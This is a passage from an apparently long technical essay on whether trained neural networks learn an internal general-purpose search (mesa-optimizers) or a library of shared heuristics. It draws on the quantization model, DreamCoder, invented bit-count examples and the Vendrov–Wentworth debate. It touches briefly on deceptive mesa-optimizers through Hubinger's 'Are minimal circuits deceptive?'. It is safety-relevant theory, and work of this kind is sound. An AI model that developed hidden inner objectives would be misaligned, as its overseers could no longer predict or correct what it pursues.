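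They also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed how a change in each parameter would affect the prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar patterns, assuming that the same part of the network handled them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with the theory but not a strict test, especially since the grouping method assumed that each token needs only one skill.

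Under the quantization model, a network can keep improving without a search by learning rarer and rarer skills. But the theory also allows for a search, because a quantum can be any indivisible module, including a retargetable search. If that search helped with many tokens, training should find it early. This prediction relies on the assumption that all skills are the same size, and a general search might take far more room than a fact about the Eiffel Tower. The quantization model therefore supports gradual accumulation more than it supports a network made only of specialists.

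### From separate skills to shared ones

The 2023 model also leaves out sharing, because it treats skills as independent, whereas a library needs skills that build on one another. Michaud and colleagues noted that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that the quanta researchers discover often don't correspond to skills a person can interpret.

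Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put the dependencies in. In their version, the time a network needs to learn a skill depends on two quantities:

$$T_q \;\propto\; \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

The demand *p<sub>q</sub>* is the share of examples that need the skill *q*, and the conditional complexity κ<sub>q</sub> is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, computing the eighth power of a number may be hard to learn directly, but it is much easier for a network that can already square numbers, because squaring three times gives the same result. A shared component makes later skills easier to learn, which favors learning the component first.

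However, the network doesn't always build a child skill on its parent. Suppose the parent has a difficulty of 1 and a demand of 1, and the child has a difficulty of 4 if the network learns it directly. If the child's demand is 1.1, learning it directly would take about 3.6 units of time and the parent takes only 1, so the network learns the parent first and can reuse it. If the child's demand is 5, learning it directly takes only 0.8 units, so the network may learn it as a separate routine before the parent exists.

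Minniti and colleagues observed this kind of switch in small networks trained on logical tasks. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks in the training data, the networks learned the parents first. When they appeared 5 times as often, the networks learned most of the children first, and a description in terms of direct routines fitted the loss better. The target functions were the same in both cases. This is a problem for any simple argument from compression, including the argument for a library, because the same tasks can lead to shared parts or separate routines depending on how often each appears in the training data, even though the version with shared parts may be shorter.

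In another experiment, 32 tasks each combined a private rule with one rule that all of them shared. The output was 0 only if both rules gave 1. One task's loss fell first to about half a bit, as expected if the network had learned only the private rule. When that rule gives 0, the output must be 1, but when it gives 1, the output depends on the shared rule and the network can only guess. The loss later fell almost to zero as the network learned the shared rule. Minniti and colleagues also trained a transformer to write numerals as English words, and built a model from reusable units that kept much of the transformer's behavior. English number names are an easy case because the language builds them from a few reusable words.

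Other researchers have questioned when skills are learned and whether each is learned all at once. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. An alternative model, in which skills are learned one after another like falling dominoes, seems to match published results better, although the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling. In the experiments of *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up internal features before suddenly mastering a task, so a sudden jump in performance doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned the underlying parts all at once.

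*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to argue that model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, because repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* treats discrete skills as one of two cases. Some datasets consist of separate clusters, which suit the quantization model, while others form a continuous surface that a network approximates ever more finely. If language is partly of the continuous kind, a list of skills cannot fully describe a language model.

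### A mixture of rules and fragments of search

*Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts a messy stack of heuristics with search-like abilities, and compares this to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to work through a tree of moves and relies on instinct. But years of slower analysis have shaped that instinct, so it often picks the move that a search would have found. The paper predicts that current networks similarly use rules that approximate the results of optimization, and some rules that contain small pieces of it.

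Their main reason is how transformers are built. Information passes through each layer once, and different layers have different weights. A procedure that repeats the same step ten times therefore needs ten copies of the step, and the authors doubt that storing them is a good use of space, even ignoring run time. A commenter replied that one layer can do many things at once, so a network could have room for copies of a search that helped with many kinds of tasks. The author who answered still thought it unlikely, but was very uncertain.

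This limit affects shared components too. A rule in layer ten can serve thousands of tasks, but a routine that needs the rule's result in layer five must have another copy of the rule. So a transformer saves much more space when different tasks use the same component than when one task needs it several times in a row. A model that writes out its reasoning partly avoids this limit, because it runs all its layers again for every token.

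Another commenter agreed that networks would mostly use refined rules, but expected some generally useful problem-solving circuits that many other parts of the network call on. This is close to a library with a search subroutine, except that the commenter didn't expect the circuits to resemble a standard tree search. The author asked what such modules would look like. This is a fair question, because a general, reusable module unlike any known search would be hard to recognize.

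*Searching for Search* explains why a search inside a network is hard to recognize. Chess masters treat a familiar group of pawns as one unit and think in terms of threats rather than individual squares, and a search over threats may never represent a complete sequence of moves. A researcher who looked inside a network for lists of possible moves could miss such a search and conclude that the network uses a bag of heuristics.

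Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing an evaluation of candidates where there is none. They often train a small extra model, called a probe, to read a concept from a network's internal activity. A probe for "king safety" in a chess network might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety. Even if a representation looks like an evaluation, the network may not use it as one. Changing the representation and observing the effect on the network's play is a better test, but concepts are entangled, so an intervention can easily disrupt play for unrelated reasons.

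### What would count against the view

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* says the biggest weakness of its heuristics hypothesis is that it tends to explain too much. With an unlimited number of rules, almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics, including a tree search. The post tries to fix this by adding that people would be able to understand the resulting rules. A commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because everyone understands a single logic gate, but a computer made of billions of them is practically impossible to understand gate by gate.

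The same reader suggested limits that would turn the idea into a real hypothesis. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others below it, pass on at most 30 bits, or serve fewer than five different uses across the data. The author preferred to do more empirical work before committing to such limits, and accepted that the hypothesis made few concrete predictions so far. The limit on uses would be odd for a library, whose advantage is that some components have many uses.

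The evidence is also biased because, as the author points out, researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures. We should therefore expect a growing catalogue of simple rules whether or not networks also search. For the same reason, failing to find a search is weak evidence that networks don't search.

The clearest evidence against the narrower claim, that networks rely on specialists with shared parts and no general search, would be the retargetable module that Wentworth's view predicts. *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that a general model would use different circuits for choosing moves in chess and in Go, although the same tree search could handle both. If researchers found one circuit comparing moves in both games, the mixture of circuits would be much less messy than predicted. It also predicts that networks trained to pack the most valuable items under a weight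 limit would not rediscover the textbook methods, and one author wrote that finding such a method would change their view considerably.

The pace of learning is a less direct test. On the heuristics view, models should become very good at some things while staying bad at others, and there is less reason to expect sudden jumps. Wentworth thought that general capability might rise quickly once a system learned to search. A sudden improvement in many tasks would support his view only if the tasks had little in common except the need to plan, because a new shared component can also improve many tasks at once. Olsson and colleagues saw something like this when induction heads formed and models abruptly became better at learning from their prompts.

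## Whether a library or a search has the shorter description

Memorized answers take far more space than either a library of shared components or a general search. A preference for short programs would favor whichever of these two needs fewer bits. Researchers can't yet count those bits for a large network, but an invented example shows which quantities matter most.

### Counting the bits for many tasks

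Suppose a program must handle *N* different tasks. All the figures in this example are illustrative, and the arithmetic comes from no published study.

With separate specialists, each task has its own 500-bit routine, so the program takes 500*N* bits.

A library might hold 50 shared components of 400 bits each, or 20,000 bits in total. Each task is then a recipe of five calls to these components. Naming one of 50 components takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.64 bits, so a recipe takes 28.2 bits and the whole program takes 20,000 + 28.2*N*. (Five components hold more bits than one specialist because a specialist can skip every case that its own task never raises.)

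A search needs a procedure that generates and compares plans, which might take 5,000 bits, and a world model that predicts each plan's outcome, which might take 30,000 bits. Each task then needs only a goal. If a goal takes 20 bits, the program for *N* tasks takes 35,000 + 20*N* bits.

The search could also use the library's components to predict consequences. It would then need no world model of its own, and the total would be 25,000 + 20*N*.

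| Tasks | Separate specialists | Library | Search with its own world model | Search that reuses the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,000 | 22,800 | 37,000 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 48,200 | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 302,200 | 235,000 | 225,000 |

The library becomes shorter than separate specialists at 43 tasks, when the tasks call each component about four times on average. It stays shorter than a search with its own world model until about 1,825 tasks. Adding a search to a program that already has the library takes only 5,000 bits and saves 8.2 bits per task, so it shortens the total description after about 608 tasks. At 1,000 tasks, then, the library with an added search is shorter than the library alone, which is shorter than a stand-alone search.

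This assumes that the library's components can predict things. A search can make predictions with a component that works out which squares a knight attacks or where a street leads. A rule like "attack when the king is exposed" can help choose a move but can't predict what will happen next. If the library were mostly such rules, the search would have to supply most of its own world model, and its description would be closer to 35,000 bits than to 25,000.

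When there are many tasks, the bits needed for each task matter more than the bits needed only once. If recipes needed three calls instead of five, they would take 16.9 bits, and neither search would ever have a shorter description than the library. If goals took 28 bits instead of 20, the search with its own world model would need more than 68,000 tasks to become shorter than the library. With 10-bit goals, it would need about 820.

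Search therefore has the advantage on tasks where the criterion for success is shorter than the list of steps. For a journey, the address doesn't get longer when the destination is farther away, but the list of turns does. Tactful refusals may favor a library, because a routine for writing them could be fairly short, while a criterion that ranks them above every other text might take a lot of bits. A program with both a library and a search could store either a routine or a criterion for each task, whichever is shorter, plus one bit to mark which it is.

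Suppose the library doubles to 100 components, which cuts each recipe from five calls to three. The library's fixed length rises to 40,000 bits, but a recipe now takes only 19.9 bits, about as many as a goal. The larger library's total description becomes shorter than the smaller one's after about 2,400 tasks, and it grows at about the same rate as a stand-alone search's. The search that reuses the smaller library is still about 15,000 bits shorter than the larger library.

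### Diversity when some tuning is shared

Hubinger and colleagues argued in their toy model that more diverse environments favor search, but they assumed that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. We can relax this by adding a kind of training effort that helps everywhere. The following extension and its numbers are not in the 2019 paper:

$$\max_{q,\,x} \; q + x + \frac{P - q - f(x)}{N}, \qquad 0 \le q \le Q, \quad q + f(x) \le P$$

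As before, *P* is the total training effort, *N* the number of instances, *x* the bits of search per instance and *f(x)* the training effort they require. The new term *q* is the number of bits of shared tuning. Training supplies these bits once and every instance gets all of them, while the remaining tuning is still divided by *N*. The cap *Q* represents how much structure all the instances have in common. If *Q* is zero, this is the original model.

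Let *P* and *N* both be 1,000, and let *f(x)* = *x*²/10, so that each extra bit of search costs more than the last.

| Common structure *Q* | Best shared tuning *q* | Best search *x* | Bits per instance | Bits per instance without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 400 | 400 | 77.5 | 477.5 | 400.6 |
| 1,000 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |

With no common structure, all the training goes into search, which raises each instance from 1 bit to 100. When *Q* is 400, it is best to use all the shared tuning, and the remaining 600 bits of training provide 77.5 bits of search. When *Q* is 1,000, search is worth adding only up to 5 bits. Beyond that, an extra bit of search takes more training than a bit of shared tuning and helps each instance by the same amount.

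The effect of *N*, the number of instances, depends on *Q*. When *Q* is zero, the best *x* rises from 10 with two instances to its maximum of 100 with twenty. When *Q* is 1,000, the best *x* is 5 with either two instances or two million. A large *N* makes unshared tuning nearly worthless, but it doesn't penalize a model for lacking search.

Most real tuning probably helps with some instances and not others. If a bit of tuning helps a fraction *s* of instances, it contributes *s* bits per instance on average, and search is the better use of training effort when *f′(x)* is less than 1/*s*. For example, if a bit of search takes ten bits of training, search is better than any tuning that helps fewer than one instance in ten. The original condition, that *f′(x)* be less than *N*, is the special case where each bit of tuning helps exactly one instance. An induction head is near the other extreme,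 where tuning helps every instance, because repetition occurs in nearly every kind of text.

The extension's most serious simplification is probably that it treats *Q* and *N* as independent. Adding poems and tax returns to a set of mazes greatly reduces the structure that all the tasks share, while adding another ten thousand mazes leaves it about the same. Adding dissimilar tasks favors search in this model because it lowers *Q*. Anyone claiming that diverse training leads to search therefore needs to specify whether the tasks are merely numerous or also have little in common.

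The model also adds the bits together, although they can overlap. If shared tuning has already narrowed 1,024 policies to two, a search can contribute only one more bit. There is also a limit on *x* because, as Hubinger and colleagues noted, a trained model has limited computing power when it runs.

Finally, the extension assumes that shared tuning doesn't affect how much tuning search needs, whereas in the bit count a library greatly reduced the number of bits search needed. Suppose 400 bits of shared tuning halved the tuning needed for search, so that *f(x)* was *x*²/20. The remaining 600 bits of training would then be enough for about 110 bits of search, more than the 100 in the case with no sharing. Shared components can thus increase the amount of search that training favors, even though they reduce the need for it.

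### A system that scores its own library

Researchers in program synthesis, which aims to build systems that write programs, have had to deal with libraries and search together. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that learns a library of functions and judges it by description length. A typical task gives the system a few examples, such as lists of numbers and the same lists in sorted order, and asks for a program that turns one into the other. The system repeats three phases:

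1. While "awake", it looks for a program that solves each task, using the functions in its current library.
2. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites the programs it has found to expose common pieces and adds the most useful pieces to the library as new functions.
3. In the second sleep phase, it trains a neural network to guess from a task's examples which functions the solution will use. The training data include random programs made from the library, which the researchers call dreams.

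For tasks with a right or wrong answer, the score in the first sleep phase comes down to the following quantity, which the system tries to make as small as possible:

$$\text{bits}(L) + \sum_{x} \min_{\rho} \, \text{bits}(\rho \mid L)$$

Here *L* is the library, *x* is a task, and ρ ranges over rewritten versions of the program that solved *x*. Like 20,000 + 28.2*N*, this sum has a fixed term for the shared parts and a term for each task's recipe. For example, the programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number look different at first. After rewriting, both contain a piece that applies an operation to each element, and storing this piece once shortens both programs.

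A library can make code much shorter. In an example from *babble* (2022), a paper about a different library-learning method, a library shrinks a set of programs from 208 units of code to 72, including the library itself. Because the library counts toward the total, moving code into it only helps if the programs reuse that code. In DreamCoder, a sorting program takes five function calls with the learned library and 32 with only the original functions.

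Ellis and colleagues tested the system on 108 text-editing problems, such as turning a full name into initials. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent after learning from 128 other problems. This is strong evidence that a library compressing old solutions can help with new problems.

The system still has to search for each new program. It lists candidate programs, starting with those its neural network ranks as most likely, and runs each one to check whether it fits the examples. In the 2019 paper's terms, it compares candidates against a criterion it represents, even though its library is as compact as the researchers could make it.

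Ellis and colleagues explain why DreamCoder needs both a library and a neural network. The difficulty of the search grows roughly as breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth, since there are more functions to choose from. The neural network reduces breadth by ruling out unlikely functions.

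In a made-up example, a program of 32 calls, each to one of ten functions, has 10³² possible combinations. A program of five calls, each to one of thirty functions, has about 24 million. If the network can narrow each of those five calls to three plausible functions, only 243 combinations remain. In a real example, sorting, Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding the 32-call program by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years, whereas the system found the short version in under ten minutes.

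Removing either the growing library or the neural network made the system worse. On drawing pictures and building block towers, the full system solved nearly all of the new tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60 percent. The alternatives included versions that saved whole solutions as new functions without compressing them.

DreamCoder is a good example of a library that makes search practical, but its designers wrote the search by hand, so it is not evidence that training would produce one. Hubinger and colleagues expected that building a search into a system would reduce the benefit of learning one, so DreamCoder's neural network may have gained little from learning its own.

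### Short for old tasks, short for new ones

A library that gives the shortest description of past tasks may not be the best one for future tasks. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021), which builds on DreamCoder, gives an example from drawing shapes. If most shapes in the training set have sides of length 3, compression can favor a routine with that length built in, because that routine saves more bits than the more general one a programmer would probably prefer.

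*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski et al., 2026) tested whether people choose which parts to save with future tasks in mind. Sixty participants recreated patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by combining simple shapes, and they could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later. The usual score for a helper is its size multiplied by the number of programs that contain it, so a six-piece helper that appears in ten programs would score 60.

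In one of the two experiments, the patterns came in groups of four, with each group made by applying the same four operations to a hidden common shape. The researchers chose the patterns so that a person who identified the common shape would do better than one who only compressed earlier solutions. They found that participants' choices of helpers were sensitive to this hidden structure, and that models that compressed only past tasks couldn't reproduce those choices.

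Like those models, the bit count covers only tasks that the program already has to handle. A network under pressure to describe its training tasks briefly might learn components that fit those tasks a little too closely. A search could partly make up for this by combining the imperfect components in new ways, but the bit count would not include this benefit.

It's also hard to find the shortest library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues show that choosing even a single best helper is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) searches for the best helper by exploring partly written functions and discarding any that can't beat the best one found so far. Gradient descent doesn't do this search, so even a strong preference for short programs wouldn't guarantee finding the shortest one.

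### What picks the parts for a new task

In the bit count, the program stores a recipe for every task, but it can't store one for a task that wasn't in training. Fifty components allow 50⁵, or 312.5 million, recipes of five calls. Picking one takes 28.2 bits, which is also the optimization power required, in the 2019 toy model's sense. If training didn't supply those bits, something has to supply them when the program runs.

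Sometimes the input determines which components to combine, as when a user writes out every step. Otherwise, the program could have a learned router, a rule that picks components directly based on the task, without comparing the results of different choices. It could also search by trying several combinations, or predicting their results, and keeping the one that works best.

Engineers have built systems of each kind. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes systems that receive the right structure along with the task, systems that learn to select components during ordinary training, and systems that must search blindly for each task's structure. *Modular meta-learning* (2018) recombines learned modules for new tasks, and the structural information designers must supply is a few lines of code describing how a combination may change. Those lines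 do not include the modules or the test of whether a combination works.

A router can also be compact. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits and makes stored recipes unnecessary. After about 355 tasks, it would take fewer bits than the recipes it replaces. The library and router together would take 30,000 bits, which is less than any of the table's totals for 1,000 tasks. But a search could also read its goal from the input instead of storing it, and the library and search would then take 25,000 bits plus whatever it takes to read the goal. Neither total would then grow with the number of tasks, and which description was shorter would depend on whether the router or the search was smaller.

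Whether a library or a search has the shorter description probably depends on how much the input reveals about the steps. A request for a list in reverse alphabetical order nearly spells out the operations, so a small router is enough. A request for the fastest way across a city with a closed bridge specifies only an outcome. A router would have to contain some general knowledge of which steps lead to which outcomes, whereas a search can work this out for each request. A router that handled arbitrary goals in a complicated environment could therefore be very large.

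A router also needs suitable training data. According to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which studies how language models recombine reasoning steps, it isn't enough for training to cover each module separately. When a new prompt combines modules, training must already have shown a compatible way to connect them. In the experiments, after the researchers withheld some skills, adding back examples of the isolated skills wasn't enough to restore performance on long combinations. The model needed examples of the skills used together.

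This requirement is weaker than having to train on every combination. The invented library has 2,500 ordered pairs of components but 312.5 million recipes. A thousand tasks with five calls each contain 4,000 places where one component's output feeds the next. If the pairs were random, training would cover about 80 percent of them. But a new task has four such places, so the chance that training covered all four would be only about 40 percent. Real tasks aren't random and some pairs matter far more than others, so this estimate shows only that a router can be trained on most pairs and still fail on many new tasks.

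*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many positive results on recombining modules, for models that answer directly, may be artifacts of how researchers design the tests. One problem is that different sequences of modules can be equivalent. Adding 2 and then 3, for example, is the same as adding 3 and then 2, so a model that learned one order in training would pass a test on the other without recombining anything. Success on sequences that merely look new is therefore weak evidence for a general router.

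A router and a search can also work together. Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference*, trained a set of small networks, called modules, and a gating network that learned which module tends to follow which. Their simplest tasks drew on six operations, each shifting the entries of a list by a fixed number of places. Each task applied three operations in a row, and each operation always repeated for its own fixed number of steps, between three and five. The model's input did not identify the task.

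To solve a new task, the model keeps many guesses about which modules to use and in what order. At each step, it extends every guess, compares the predicted output with the correct one, and mostly keeps the guesses that predicted well. It could solve a new task from a single example without changing its weights.

When the correct output was available at every step, this worked even without the gating network, because each output showed which operation was active. When correct outputs were rare, the version without the gating network failed. A twelve-step task has about 2.2 billion possible sequences if any of the six modules can come next at any time. The regularities that the gating network learned reduce this to at most 216, since a task is a choice of three operations. Using these regularities, the full model solved tasks four times as long as those in training.

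Bakermans and colleagues also tried an ordinary recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. When they gave it a label for each task, it learned the training tasks but did poorly on new ones. This isn't a fair test of a learned router, however, because a label that never appeared in training gives the network no information about which operations the new task needs.

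Comparing module sequences is fairly clearly a search by the 2019 definition. The candidates are ways of doing the task, and the criterion is how well each one predicts the correct outputs. The designers wrote the comparison method by hand, as Ellis and colleagues did in DreamCoder. In both systems, the learned parts narrow the candidates and the hand-written part checks them.

The better the learned part is, the less checking the system has to do. If DreamCoder's neural network always ranked the right program first, the system would find it on the first attempt. A network whose router was that accurate on familiar tasks could stop comparing options on them without performing worse. The comparison matters when the router is uncertain, and it requires some way to test the options, such as examples with correct answers or a model of what each option would lead to. A network without such a test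 depends on its router alone, so it can fail on a new task even when its library contains every component the task needs.

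## Whether training rewards short programs and can afford the cost of search

The bit count rested on the assumptions that a program's running time doesn't matter and that training favors the shortest program. Both are doubtful for a real network. Ivan Vendrov (2022) based his case against the compression argument on these doubts in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, and he read Wentworth's post on general-purpose search as a reply.

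### A budget of fifty steps

Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates it evaluates, the more search-like it is. A* and gradient descent are central examples. A thermostat is not a search, even though it compares the current temperature with a target.

Human programmers often ignore running time too, because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this is why their programs so often contain an explicit search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it would need about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average to sort twenty different items.

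Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to get the best approximate answer from a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov pictures a network as at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the network uses some of that computation on candidates it then rejects, it has less left for improving a direct answer.

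Chess illustrates the trade-off. A network with fifty steps of 100 million operations each has 5 billion operations in total. If it looked four moves ahead, with 30 options at each move, it would reach 810,000 positions and have about 6,000 operations to judge each one. A network without search could use all 5 billion on the current position. Skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice would cut the 810,000 positions to about 1,800 in the best case. But the network can identify those lines only by evaluating others first, which takes sequential steps, and it has only fifty.

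Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers and that penalizing running time disfavors them, because a time penalty pushes the base optimizer to work out useful heuristics in advance. They also conjectured, calling the idea speculative, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures the total computation and the longest chain of gates measures the time.

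Evan Hubinger soon gave a reason to doubt the conjecture in the post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* Suppose every task has the form "classify this image according to these training examples". The fastest way to handle all such tasks may be to learn from the examples, which means searching for a model that fits them. A stored table of answers would probably be faster for a small number of tasks, but the computation it needs grows with the number of tasks, while the learning algorithm needs the same amount for each task.

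A commenter objected that a fast program would contain the finished policies and a rule for identifying the task. Hubinger replied that he would be surprised if anything beat gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. The commenter conceded that a lookup table would not work for unlimited inputs, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than a general optimizer.

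I agree with the commenter when the tasks share a lot of structure, and with Hubinger when they share little, because then not much can be worked out in advance. Vendrov made a similar exception for randomized mazes, where a network has few regularities to exploit and so loses little by searching. He thought a preference for simple programs could be enough to favor search there.

### Small weights and short programs

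Large networks generalize well even though they have room to memorize their training data, which suggests that training favors simplicity of some kind. Vendrov thinks the standard explanation is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Weight decay favors networks with a low L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and he sees no reason to equate a low norm with a short description.

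Wentworth proposed a test in the comments under his post. If training strongly favored short programs, developers should be able to compress GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, into a model 10 to 100 times smaller. He put the practical limit at about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two would already be a lot, since it would leave half of all directions in parameter space free to vary. He also doubted that developers could always use free directions to delete parameters. For example, if a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so one direction is free, but both weights still affect the output.

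Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that low norm and short description might be roughly equivalent. In a network with more parameters than it needs, the region around a good solution is wider when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features, so training should be more likely to land there. He called this a kind of complexity measure but wasn't sure it was description length. Vendrov replied that it would be a crux for him if low norm and short description really gave similar selection pressure.

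Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved an equivalence of this kind for looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again with a growing memory. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ. The result is

$$S(f) \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

*S(f)* is the smallest weight total of any network that computes the function *f*. A network's weight total is the sum, over all its weights, of the weight's size divided by δ and raised to a fixed power *p*. *K(f)*, the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, is the length in bits of the shortest program for *f*. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K(f)* grows.

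Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a small norm has few nonzero weights, and a short program can list where they are. In the other half of the proof, Musat shows how to pack any program into the pattern of nonzero weights. Ignoring smaller terms, a million-bit program corresponds to a sum of about 50,000 and a two-million-bit program to about 96,000.

This is closer to Bushnaq's guess than to Vendrov's, but it holds only for the best possible solution, which gradient descent may never reach. It also requires a looped network, which can run for any number of steps, so Vendrov's fixed budget doesn't apply. For ResNets, which have a fixed number of layers, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit approximating the same function. Circuit size measures the amount of computation, which is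 the quantity in the 2019 conjecture. If that conjecture is even roughly right, pressure toward small weights pushes fixed-depth networks away from search and looped networks toward the shortest program.

Experiments suggest that ordinary training penalties are poor substitutes for description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training would preserve small recurrent networks that already solved a language task perfectly, such as predicting the next symbol in strings of balanced parentheses or in nested addition formulas. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' structure and weights under one of several penalties. The description-length penalty counted the bits needed to write the network down, L1 penalized the sizes of the weights, and L2 penalized their squares.

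| Task | Starting network | Description-length penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced parentheses | 113 bits | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Parentheses and brackets | 579 bits | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Nested addition | 967 bits | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

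The percentages show how far the error on test strings was from the theoretical best. With L1 and L2, the networks got longer and less accurate. The description-length penalty kept them short, with a small loss of accuracy in two cases. When the algorithm could change only the weights, the error on balanced parentheses stayed within about 1 percent of the theoretical best for L1 and L2, but the networks still grew to 259 and 408 bits.

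Abudy and colleagues couldn't combine the description-length penalty with gradient descent, because a length in bits gives no gradient to follow. When they started gradient descent at perfect solutions to three tasks, with L1, L2 or no penalty, it drifted away every time. These networks are tiny, so I wouldn't read much into the exact numbers, but the mechanism is general. L1 and L2 favor smaller weights, which can take more bits to write. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000 instead of 1/10. Musat's theorem avoids this problem by fixing the precision of the weights.

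The meaning of "simple" is also unclear. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory defines simplicity for whole classes of models and proves that it helps generalization, whereas newer accounts of neural networks define it for individual models and have no such proof. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) criticizes the idea that a network's bias approximates one universal preference for short programs, since any predictor that can run has its own measure of description length. Which program is shortest depends on the language. Search is short in a language where loops and comparisons take little code, but a library may be shorter in one where pattern matching takes little code. None of these results shows that search is simple in the sense relevant to gradient descent.

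### Sharing inside a single pass

A transformer generally needs another copy of any step that it repeats within one pass, which makes the bit count much less favorable to search. With 10,000 tasks, adding a search to the invented library saved 77,200 bits. If each plan needs its own copies of five 400-bit components to predict its outcome, each plan adds 2,000 bits, and comparing more than 38 plans uses up the whole saving. With 1,000 tasks, the saving is only 3,200 bits, which is less than two plans require.

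A library avoids most of this computation, so a tight limit on each pass favors sharing components across tasks. However, search doesn't need extra copies of the weights if the candidates are already written in the text, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and can evaluate all the candidates in parallel.

The number of candidates affects the cost of search, and Vendrov changed his view on this point after reading Wentworth's post. He agreed that general methods of generating heuristics, such as relaxation, were a strong reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the computational overhead. He thought recursion was an even stronger reason, but only in recurrent architectures, which reuse the same weights from step to step and were out of fashion. He still rejected the compression argument.

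Some of the remaining disagreement is about words, since Wentworth's definition of search is broader than Vendrov's. In the comments on Vendrov's post, Wentworth said that people working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov estimated that they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and called this "not very search-like". By the calculation above, the hypothetical network has enough compute to evaluate about that many. Another commenter thought that if Vendrov only meant that networks won't literally go through solutions one by one, the claim wasn't very interesting for AI safety. Vendrov answered that he meant they won't behave as if they did, especially in situations unlike the training data.

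### Working out answers in advance

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes the same trade-off. A direct optimizer works out a response when it meets a problem, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer learns in advance a function from problems to solutions, then applies it. The name comes from accounting, because the computation spent on learning is spread over many uses. If solving a problem directly takes 1,000 units of computation, while training takes a million units and each use takes one, the trained function requires less total computation after about a thousand problems.

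Direct optimizers have the advantage on unfamiliar problems. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized player must train on millions of games and is only as good as its ability to generalize from them. But direct optimization works poorly when there are very many possible actions or when much of the situation is hidden. Millidge was highly uncertain, but expected advanced AI to combine the two, as the strongest chess programs do, and to amortize most of the work.

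In these terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortized optimizer produces a direct one inside it. Millidge thought the main obstacle was the architecture, since a single pass has a fixed length and does not support branching computations well. He also mentioned evidence that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems given in the prompt. They may do this by running a small iterative algorithm such as gradient descent internally, which would be a short search in Vendrov's sense.

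A library of specialists is the amortized option, because training has already determined what each routine does. Vendrov cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, as an example of how capable such a system can be. He thought it very unlikely that AlphaStar evaluated many possibilities before each action. He was less sure about AlphaZero's network without its tree search, because it was trained to imitate the results of a search.

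### Search written out as text

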